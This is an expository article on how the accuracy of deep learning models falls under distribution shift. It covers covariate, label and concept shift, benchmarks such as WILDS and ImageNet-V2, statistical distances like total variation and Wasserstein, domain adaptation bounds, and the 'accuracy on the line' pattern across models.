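# How accuracy falls as test data move away from training data: distribution shift benchmarks in deep learning

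## Background: shifted test data and two different curves

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data on which people later test or use it. Deep learning models, the many-layered neural networks behind most current image and language systems, usually lose accuracy under such a shift. The preface of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first book on the subject, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives the example of a spam filter that took years to build but may miss new types of spam. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists more serious cases, including pneumonia and sepsis detectors that fail when a different hospital adopts them.

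A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and guesses its label y, such as the species in it. The training distribution is the probability distribution over pairs (x, y) that produced the training data. Researchers usually hold back a random part of their data, train on the rest, and measure the share of correct guesses on the held-back part. This gives in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on new data from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution, and it can be low even when ID accuracy is high.

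*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between training and test. By this definition, test data are out of distribution even if they only contain familiar photographs in new proportions. Such data can still lie entirely inside the training range (statisticians call it the support), which is the set of inputs, conditions or tasks to which the training data give appreciable probability.

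### An animal classifier and its new cameras

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. They want to train a classifier on photographs from existing cameras and use it on photographs from new cameras. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested this with twenty cameras in the American Southwest. They trained on images taken by ten of the cameras on even-numbered days, then tested on images from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days and from nine cameras not used in training. All the cameras were in one region, so the animals were much the same from camera to camera.

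The classifier got 19% of animal photographs wrong at the familiar cameras and 41% wrong at the new ones. Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new cameras was still more than twice as high. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so the researchers doubted that it explained the higher error at the new ones.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, built a larger version called iWildCam2020-WILDS, with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries. A standard network trained on 243 of the cameras had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on new days at those cameras and 31.0 at 48 new cameras. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications for each species and then averages over species, so a species with a handful of photographs counts as much as one with thousands. The drop was much smaller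 in plain accuracy, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Part of the difference between the two drops may come from empty frames, which make up about a third of the photographs and are more common at some cameras than others.

Classifiers have improved since then, though unevenly. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four openly available models on photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. None of these photographs came from datasets used to train the best model, which named the species correctly in 90% of images. It uses MegaDetector, a general animal detector, to find the animal and then a regional classifier to name it. Two single-stage detectors trained on the same regional photographs as that classifier reached only about 55%, largely because they found no animal in about a quarter of the images.

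Fergus seems to give architecture too much credit by presenting the comparison as one of architecture with the training data held equal. MegaDetector, which is half of the better system, had trained on millions of images from many projects, a much wider range than the regional photographs could supply. Still, the result shows that the loss of accuracy from moving to new countries depends on the model as well as on the move.

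### What can change

The joint distribution P(x, y) factors into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y given x), how likely each label is for a given input. It also factors into P(y) and P(x given y). In each of the main kinds of shift, one of these factors changes while another stays the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. In the camera-trap images, the background, angle and lighting change, but a bobcat in front of unfamiliar rocks keeps the same label.

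Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a small numerical example. Inputs are single numbers in two clusters, centred at −2 and 2 with variance 0.5, and the label changes from one class to the other around zero. At test time the clusters move to −1 and 1. The rule connecting numbers to labels stays the same, but the share of inputs within 0.4 of zero, where the label is uncertain, rises from about 1% to about 17%. Even a classifier that used the exact rule would therefore make more mistakes.

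Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each label occurs, while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. It happens whenever ecologists install a new wildlife camera, because each camera records a different mix of species. This affects accuracy because a classifier uses label frequencies to decide ambiguous cases. Suppose two classes are equally common in training and centred at −1.5 and 1.5, again with variance 0.5, so the best cut-off is zero. If the upper class then grows to 80% of the data, the best cut-off moves to about −0.23, and a model that keeps the old one makes avoidable errors. On tabular data (records in rows and columns), *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that the gap between ID and OOD accuracy correlated with the change in label frequencies.

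Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels while the inputs themselves stay the same. For example, some ecologists label every frame in a camera-trap burst with the species that triggered the camera, including frames taken after the animal has left, while others label each frame separately. If a classifier trained under one convention is used in a project that follows the other, the correct label for the same empty photograph changes, and better recognition of animals won't fix the resulting errors. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y∣X-Shifts* (2024) notes that input changes dominate in vision and language and have drawn most of the research, so most of the benchmark evidence concerns them rather than concept shift.

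These are idealised cases, and real shifts usually mix them. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region because the backgrounds change and species appear that were not in the training data. The terminology is not settled. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies the appearance of a new class as label shift, although a new species also changes the inputs.

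A change of background probably affects an animal classifier because the classifier relies on a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Beery, Van Horn and Perona give the example of a commercial image-recognition service that labelled a cow on an alpine pasture correctly and with near certainty, but missed a cow on a beach. Grass is good evidence for "cow" as long as nearly all the cows stand on grass. A fixed camera makes this reliance on background more likely, since it photographs the same few species against the same few bushes for months. Koh and colleagues suspect that their network learned such pairings of species and place.

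### Three families of benchmark

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. The same division applies to other kinds of data. Natural shifts come from collecting real data with new cameras or in new hospitals, places or years, and synthetic shifts come from altering or generating data.

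Rebuilt test sets are the mildest natural shifts in common use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the steps used to create two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as closely as they could. They drew the new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 images) and ImageNet-V2 (10,000), from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. CIFAR-10 suited this work partly because the larger collection behind it has finer labels, which help match the new images to the old (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.

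Besides the camera traps, the ten field datasets in WILDS include tumour slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different years and regions, and product reviews by different customers. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance, and they list several real shifts that did not. WILDS is therefore useful for studying harmful shifts, but a poor guide to how often shifts do harm.

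Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Researchers still use it, though *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the fifth level because the corruption often makes the object impossible to see.

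A drop from ID to OOD accuracy can mean that the model transfers badly, or merely that the new data are inherently harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a wheat-head detector that does worse in a region where the heads grow closer together, though a detector trained in that region would do poorly too. The cleanest remedy is to compare the model with one trained on the new distribution, but this requires many labels from that distribution. For the camera traps, they instead assigned cameras to training and test at random, so that neither group should be harder on average. Taori and colleagues cite work showing that people do about as well on ImageNet-V2 as on the original images, so the new images seem to be harder only for models.

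### One point per model, or one curve per model

Researchers draw two quite different plots from these benchmarks, and both can look like evidence that accuracy falls "predictably".

The scatter plot of models holds the shift fixed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) train many models on the same distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the random seed and so on. They test every model on the same ID and OOD test sets and plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. For many shifts, including the move to new camera traps, the points fall close to a straight line once both axes are suitably rescaled.

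The degradation curve plots a single model's accuracy against shift magnitude, which is how far the test distribution lies from the training distribution. Shift magnitude can be expressed as a statistical distance or as the setting of a severity scale such as that of ImageNet-C. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, draw such curves and point out that most benchmarks keep the degree of shift largely fixed. On such benchmarks, two models with very different curves can have the same ID and OOD scores.

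In an invented example, models A, B and C have in-distribution accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. In the gradual scenario, each model loses five percentage points with every step of shift. In the sudden scenario, accuracy stays the same for three steps and then drops sharply.

| Shift magnitude | Gradual: A | Gradual: B | Gradual: C | Sudden: A | Sudden: B | Sudden: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
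| 0 (ID) | 70 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 1 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose the benchmark is at magnitude 4. Both scenarios then give the same scatter plot, with points at (70, 50), (80, 60) and (90, 70), all on a line where OOD accuracy is 20 percentage points below ID accuracy. From this line, we can predict that a new model with 85% ID accuracy will score 65% at this shift, which will be right in both scenarios if the model behaves like the others. At magnitude 5, the same model would score 60% in one scenario and 25% in the other, but we can't tell from the scatter plot which scenario applies.

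It would not help to draw a scatter plot at every magnitude and find a perfect line each time. In general the lines have the form

OOD accuracy at magnitude s = a(s) + b(s) × ID accuracy,

where a and b are the same for all models. The points line up at each s whatever a and b do as s grows. In the table b is always 1, and a falls either steadily or off a cliff. Straightness is a fact about how models compare with one another at one shift. The shape of a degradation curve depends on how a and b change between shifts, which a single scatter plot cannot reveal.

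Smooth degradation curves don't guarantee a trend across models either. For example, three models could each decline in a straight line over four steps, from 70% to 62%, from 80% to 40% and from 90% to 58%, and the scatter plot at magnitude 4 would have no useful trend.

Averaging over severities, as the ImageNet-C score does, also hides the shape of the curve. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five severity levels and divide by the same sum for an older network, AlexNet. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but two different curves can have nearly the same average. Model C in the table averages 75% over magnitudes 1 to 5 in the gradual scenario and 74% in the sudden one.

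The scatter plots therefore don't show how one model's accuracy changes as the test data move further from the training data. Accuracy might fall smoothly, in which case a few measurements under mild shift would be enough to predict how far it falls under a stronger one. Or it might hold steady while the test inputs still resemble something in the training data, then drop sharply once they leave the training range, in which case mild tests would give little warning. The pattern could differ between shifts, or between models under the same shift.

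Researchers can set the severity of a synthetic shift, but usually not that of a natural one. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Degradation curves are therefore easiest to draw for synthetic shifts, which matter least to an ecologist with a new camera. To draw them for natural shifts, researchers first need a way to measure how far apart two real datasets are.

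## How the size of a shift is measured

Researchers measure the size of a natural shift by the statistical distance between the training and test data. For a synthetic shift, they can use the setting that produced it, such as a noise level or an angle of rotation. By either measure, a larger shift doesn't always come with a larger loss of accuracy.

### Statistical distances

Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

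TV(P, Q) = max over events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

Total variation is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. If night photographs make up 10% of the images from old cameras and 60% of those from new ones, the total variation is at least 0.5, and it is higher if some other event differs more. There are far too many possible events to check them all. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) notes that total variation can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions.

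A practical substitute is to train a second classifier that guesses which of the two datasets an example came from. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), turned the error rate e of this domain classifier into a distance, now usually called the proxy A-distance:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e) = 2 − 4e.

The proxy A-distance is 0 when the domain classifier guesses at random (e = 0.5) and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *OoD-Bench* that the best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of ½∫max(p, q), where p and q are the densities of P and Q. This equals (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation between P and Q, so that classifier would give a proxy A-distance of exactly 2TV. Real domain classifiers do worse, so the proxy tends to underestimate 2TV.

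The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats P as a pile of earth that someone has to reshape into Q. It is the smallest average distance over which they must carry the earth:

W(P, Q) = min over pairings of E[distance between x and z],

where each pairing matches draws x from P with draws z from Q. If a sensor that always read 0 now always reads 1, both the total variation and the Wasserstein distance are 1. If it now reads 100, the total variation is still 1 but the Wasserstein distance is 100. With many features, people often compute the distance for each feature separately and average the results. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, does this and notes that it leaves out dependencies between features.

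Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, which is a similarity score that is high for nearby examples and close to zero for distant ones. It compares similarity within each dataset with similarity between them:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and z and z′ from Q. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel.

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (2009) defines total variation, Wasserstein distance and MMD in the same way. Each is the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, but they differ in which functions they allow. Total variation allows any function with values between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance allows only functions that change by at most one per unit of distance, and MMD allows only smooth functions built from the kernel.

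The following table shows how measures of shift change as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 moves. The proxy A-distance assumes the best possible domain classifier, and MMD uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| Distance moved | Total variation | Proxy A-distance | Wasserstein | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.766 | 1 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 1.365 | 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 1.909 | 4 | 1.074 |
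| 8 | 0.9999 | 1.9999 | 8 | 1.155 |

Only the Wasserstein distance keeps growing at the same rate. The others level off once the two distributions hardly overlap.

The measured distance also depends on how researchers represent the data. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues compared financial news with biomedical abstracts. With about 3 million raw features, the proxy A-distance was 1.796, which means the domain classifier was right about 95% of the time. Compressing the features to 200 lowered the distance to 0.211 with a method that exploits words common to both kinds of text, and to 0.223 with a random projection. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the news had an error rate on the biomedical text of 25.3% with the raw features, 21.6% with the first compression and 56.1% with the random projection. The two compressions gave almost the same distance but very different error rates, apparently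 because the random projection discarded information the tagger needed.

A single distance can also hide what kind of difference it measures. Ye and colleagues split features that don't determine the label into the set S of values that occur in only one of the datasets and the set T of values that occur in both. They then define

diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y given z) − q(y given z)| dz.

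Diversity shift is high when the test data have new features, and correlation shift is high when familiar features go with different labels. Images from four of the *Terra Incognita* cameras scored 0.92 on diversity and 0.00 on correlation. Handwritten digits whose colours match the labels differently at test time scored 0.00 on diversity and 0.55 on correlation. ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, scored 0.01 and 0.49. In theory neither score can exceed 1, but the diversity estimate for tumour slides from different hospitals was 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80, so some of these estimates are very rough.

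### Settings of a generator

The setting that controls a synthetic shift is known exactly, whereas a statistical distance has to be estimated. The setting is also repeatable and usually has an obvious zero.

The size of a shift depends on how far the test setting is from the one used in training. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from traffic control. The system did best with about 4,000 vehicles, almost the same volume as in training, and did worse with either more or fewer. Performance therefore rises and then falls as the number of vehicles increases, although it gets worse as the data move away from training in either direction.

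### What the distance guarantees

Total variation limits how much accuracy can change, and the proof takes one step. Let C be the set of pairs (x, y) for which a model gives the right label. Then ID accuracy is P(C) and OOD accuracy is Q(C). Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, and C is one of those events, so

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| = |P(C) − Q(C)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

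Here P and Q are distributions over inputs and labels together. If ID accuracy is 90%, OOD accuracy must be between 88% and 92% when the total variation is 0.02, but can be anything from 0% to 100% when it is 0.9.

The bound is uninformative for most shifts of practical interest. Every fixed camera has its own background, so a domain classifier could probably distinguish images from old and new cameras nearly every time. If it were right 99% of the time, the total variation would be at least 0.98. The bound would then have allowed any result, although accuracy in the larger camera-trap benchmark fell by only about four percentage points.

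Even a tiny Wasserstein distance gives no such guarantee by itself. If all the inputs lie just on the correct side of a classifier's decision boundary, a very small movement can put them all on the wrong side.

The total variation bound has to cover every conceivable event, including ones that no realistic classifier could pick out. Ben-David and colleagues therefore derived a bound for a chosen family H of classifiers, such as all linear ones. For two-class problems, and any classifier h in the family,

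OOD error of h ≤ ID error of h + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The distance d(P, Q), called the HΔH-divergence, is based on the probability that two classifiers in H disagree. It is twice the largest difference between this probability under P and under Q, over all pairs of classifiers in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of ID error and OOD error that any single classifier in H can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

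The proof has three steps:

1. On the OOD data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. The OOD error of h is therefore at most the OOD error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree there.
2. By the definition of d, the rate of disagreement on the OOD data is at most ½ d higher than on the ID data.
3. On the ID data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their ID errors.

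Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

λ is hard to estimate because it depends on labels from the new distribution. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of these labels to estimate it well would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. But λ cannot be ignored in general. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that bringing two datasets closer together may not help if no classifier does well on both, as would happen if two camera-trap projects labeled the same empty frames by opposite rules.

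The distance d needs no labels, but estimating it from samples adds another term to the bound. With m unlabelled examples from each distribution, this term is

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family H is, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 word features (v = 1,601) and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. For m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term alone comes to about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type.

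They did not use the bound as a numerical forecast, and left this term out of their comparison. When a classifier trained on book or DVD reviews was tested on clothing reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. The distance was still useful for ranking, since training on product types further from clothing gave higher error on the clothing reviews.

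Miller and colleagues make the related objection that such bounds can only show that OOD accuracy is predictable by showing that it is close to ID accuracy. The bounds therefore can't explain why, across many models, OOD accuracy is often much lower than ID accuracy and still easy to predict from it.

### Equal distances with unequal losses

The distance between the training and test distributions may be a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost, as a small example shows. Suppose two classes are equally common and each input has two features. The first feature has mean 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The second has mean 0 in both. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The best classifier uses only the sign of the first feature and has an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution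 function.

Now move each class by two units and let the points keep their labels. Whatever the direction, the total variation over inputs and labels is 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.683. The accuracy of the original classifier depends entirely on the direction:

| Change | Total variation, inputs and labels | Wasserstein, inputs only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Both classes move along the second feature | 0.683 | 2 | 84.1% |
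| Both classes move the same way along the first feature | 0.683 | 2 | 57.9% |
| The classes move apart along the first feature | 0.683 | 1.83 | 99.9% |
| The classes swap places | 0.683 | 0 | 15.9% |

The classifier does not use the second feature, so a change in it does not affect accuracy. When both classes move up along the first feature, nearly all the positive examples stay on the correct side of zero, but most of the negative ones cross it, and accuracy is ½[Φ(3) + Φ(−1)] = 57.9%. When the classes move apart, the task becomes easier.

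If the classes swap places, accuracy falls by 68.3 percentage points, the maximum that the total variation bound allows. Tightening the bound would therefore require more information about the model or the shift. The distribution of inputs stays the same because the two clouds of points have only exchanged labels, so any distance computed from unlabelled inputs would be zero, even though this is the most damaging shift in the table.

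### Severity scales are arbitrary

The units in this example at least had a geometric meaning, whereas the levels of a severity scale often have only an order. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the step between them need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Whether a degradation curve looks smooth depends heavily on the sizes of these steps.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% on clean images and falls by one percentage point for every 0.01 of added noise. Two benchmark designers each choose five noise levels in increasing order.

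| Severity level | Noise, first designer | Accuracy | Noise, second designer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.02 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.04 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.06 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.52 | 38% |

For the same model and the same kind of noise, the first designer would report a steady decline in accuracy and the second a sudden drop at level 4. Conversely, a designer can make a sharp drop look gradual by placing most of the levels within the range where accuracy falls fastest.

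Statistical distances don't solve this problem, because each has its own scale. In the earlier table, as a normal distribution moves from 4 to 8 units away, the Wasserstein distance doubles but total variation rises only from 0.954 to 0.9999. If a model's accuracy fell by ten percentage points per unit over that range, a plot against Wasserstein distance would show a straight line. A plot against total variation would show the whole 40-point loss in the last 5% of the axis, where it would look like a sudden drop.

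Relabelling the severity levels without changing their order can stretch or compress a curve like this, but it doesn't affect whether accuracy recovers at some higher severity or which of two models does better at a given setting. A true jump would also remain under any continuous relabelling, but tests at five levels can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Calling a decline "smooth" or "abrupt" therefore makes little sense without naming the scale. The most useful scales are probably ones that matter to the model's users, such as years since training or degrees of warming.

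### Distances and losses in practice

Real data can shift in directions much like the harmless and harmful ones in the two-class example. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studied PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies tissue images by comparing them with short text descriptions. The slides came from five hospitals. Three used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different type. Half of the images from each source contained tumour. The model had not trained on any of these hospitals' images, and the researchers did not update it.

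The comparison used 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital. Each batch's distance from the reference data was divided by the typical distance for batches drawn from the reference data itself. For both hospitals, this ratio was about 25 by MMD and by Wasserstein distance. The domain classifier's score roughly doubled from its baseline. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on this measure, so doubling to about 1 should mean nearly perfect separation.

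Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random normal one. At the first new hospital, AUC fell by about 0.25 in every batch. At the second, it rose by 0.03 to 0.05. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, was nevertheless smaller at the first hospital, at about 130 times the baseline compared with 270 times at the second.

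Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it shows that the data changed but not whether the change does harm. Their result is a clear counterexample to the idea that distance determines loss, but it comes from only two shifts, however many batches they drew. Their reference data were also not the model's training data, so the second hospital's data may have been far from the reference data but close to some of the training data. Distances like these are useful for deciding when to check a model, but forecasting its accuracy without labels requires other signals.

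Larger distances between training and test data went with larger errors in a study of Californian wildfires. In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) used records of 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020, including 380 on which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained models, none of them deep networks, to predict the probability of such growth from weather and land conditions. They then applied the models to the same days, but changed the temperature and the resulting dryness to match either a pre-industrial climate or the climate at the end of this century under very high emissions.

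To measure the shift, the researchers trained a domain classifier to distinguish present-day conditions from each altered version. The proxy A-distance was 0.405 for the pre-industrial climate and 1.378 for the future one, which correspond to classifier accuracies of about 60% and 84%. Nobody can observe fires in either climate, so the researchers measured error in simulations where they had set the true probabilities. The mean calibration error, which is the gap between the average predicted probability and the average true one, was 0.00126 in the pre-industrial climate and 0.00632 in the future one.

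This fivefold rise probably overstates how much worse the predictions became. By the study's estimates, extreme growth is about two and a half times as common in the future climate as in the pre-industrial one, so the error relative to the true rate only roughly doubled.

The two climates also differ from the present in opposite directions. When Chou and colleagues divided the present-day records into eight groups by temperature, calibration error rose from 0.0008 in the coolest group to 0.0288 in the hottest. The pre-industrial climate moves the data towards cool days, where the models were already accurate, and the future climate moves the data towards hot days, where the models were not. Two scenarios are too few to separate the effect of distance from the effect of direction.

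The relation between distance and loss of performance can also reverse. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated text on the output of language models other than the one they had trained on. The rank correlations between the loss of performance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common statistical distance, were negative (−0.298 and −0.443), so if anything the detectors lost less on text that was further from their training data.

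## Accuracy on the line: the evidence

Statistical distance is often a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose under a shift, and other models' results under the same shift are usually a much better one. Researchers found this pattern while checking whether years of work on the same image benchmarks had produced models that did well only on those benchmarks' own test sets.

### Rebuilding two test sets

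Researchers should ideally use a test set only once, after finishing a model, but in practice they try many changes and keep the ones that raise test accuracy. Their models may gradually come to fit the peculiarities of one set of images, an effect called adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to look for it. If adaptive overfitting explained the loss of accuracy on the new images, newer models should have lost the most, because they come after more rounds of selection.

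On CIFAR-10, the most accurate models lost the least accuracy. The best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while random features, an older method that doesn't use deep learning, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, an earlier report on the CIFAR-10 part of the work, described the same pattern. Across all the models, each extra percentage point on the original test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one.

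On ImageNet the figure was 1.11, and the drops in accuracy were more similar across models. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The top model ranked third on the new images, while the model ranked 21st kept its position.

Chance can't explain these drops, because the sampling error for 10,000 images is only about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that had lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

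### Why the new images were harder

The size of the ImageNet drop depended heavily on how the researchers chose the images. They asked crowd workers whether each candidate photograph showed the object named by its label, and called the share who said yes the selection frequency. They then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. The one now known as ImageNet-V2 had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the original images, and accuracy on it was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower on a set with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on a set with an average of 0.93. On all three sets, the models' accuracies fell close to a straight line when plotted against their original accuracies.

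ImageNet-V2 was much harder than the original ImageNet even though its images were chosen to match the original's selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the matching. With only about ten workers rating each image, some images score too high by luck. The candidates came from a web search and included many poor examples, so a candidate that scored 7 out of 10 was probably worse than its score suggested. An original image with the same score was probably better than its score suggested, because ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the poor examples.

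When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Labelling is also part of the problem. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and found that the gap between the two test sets shrank substantially when they accounted for every valid label.

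So the 11-point drop exaggerates how badly the models transfer. But the straight line appeared on all three test sets, including the one on which accuracy rose, so it isn't necessarily an artefact too.

### From accuracies to a line

Miller and colleagues tested how far this pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. For each shift, they drew a scatter plot of many models' ID and OOD accuracies. Before fitting a line, they applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to both accuracies. The line therefore has the form

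Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v.

The transform turns accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% into 0.84, 1.28 and 1.64. The step from 80% to 90% becomes 0.44 and the step from 90% to 95% becomes 0.36, although the second step covers half as many percentage points. This makes some sense, because each step halves the number of errors.

In the CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues, the best network lost less than a quarter as many percentage points of accuracy as a random-features model, but their losses were almost identical on the probit scale.

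| Model | Original test set | New test set | Loss in points | Loss on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

Subtracting 0.45 from a model's transformed ID accuracy and converting the result back gives a reasonable forecast of its accuracy under this shift. Models with ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would score about 65%, 80% and 88%, respectively, on the new images.

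A line through the untransformed accuracies also fits well over a narrow range, but it can't hold for all accuracies. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the original test set. Miller and colleagues report that the transform raised R² from 0.98 to 1.0, after rounding, for ImageNet-V2 and for CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt version of CIFAR-10. R² is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for.

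### How well the line fits

The experiments involved more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to the large networks of the time. There were about 100,000 evaluations, many of them using partly trained versions of the same model. The table shows some of the fits.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
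| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (rebuilt) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original images with synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Same objects on new surfaces | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
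| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Small differences in R² can mean large differences in how far models fall from the line. A model's typical distance from the line is √(1 − R²) times the overall spread of the models' transformed OOD scores. This distance is 6% of the spread for ImageNet-V2, 34% for the pretrained camera-trap models and 68% for those trained from scratch. For the models trained from scratch, knowing a model's ID score narrows down its OOD score only a little.

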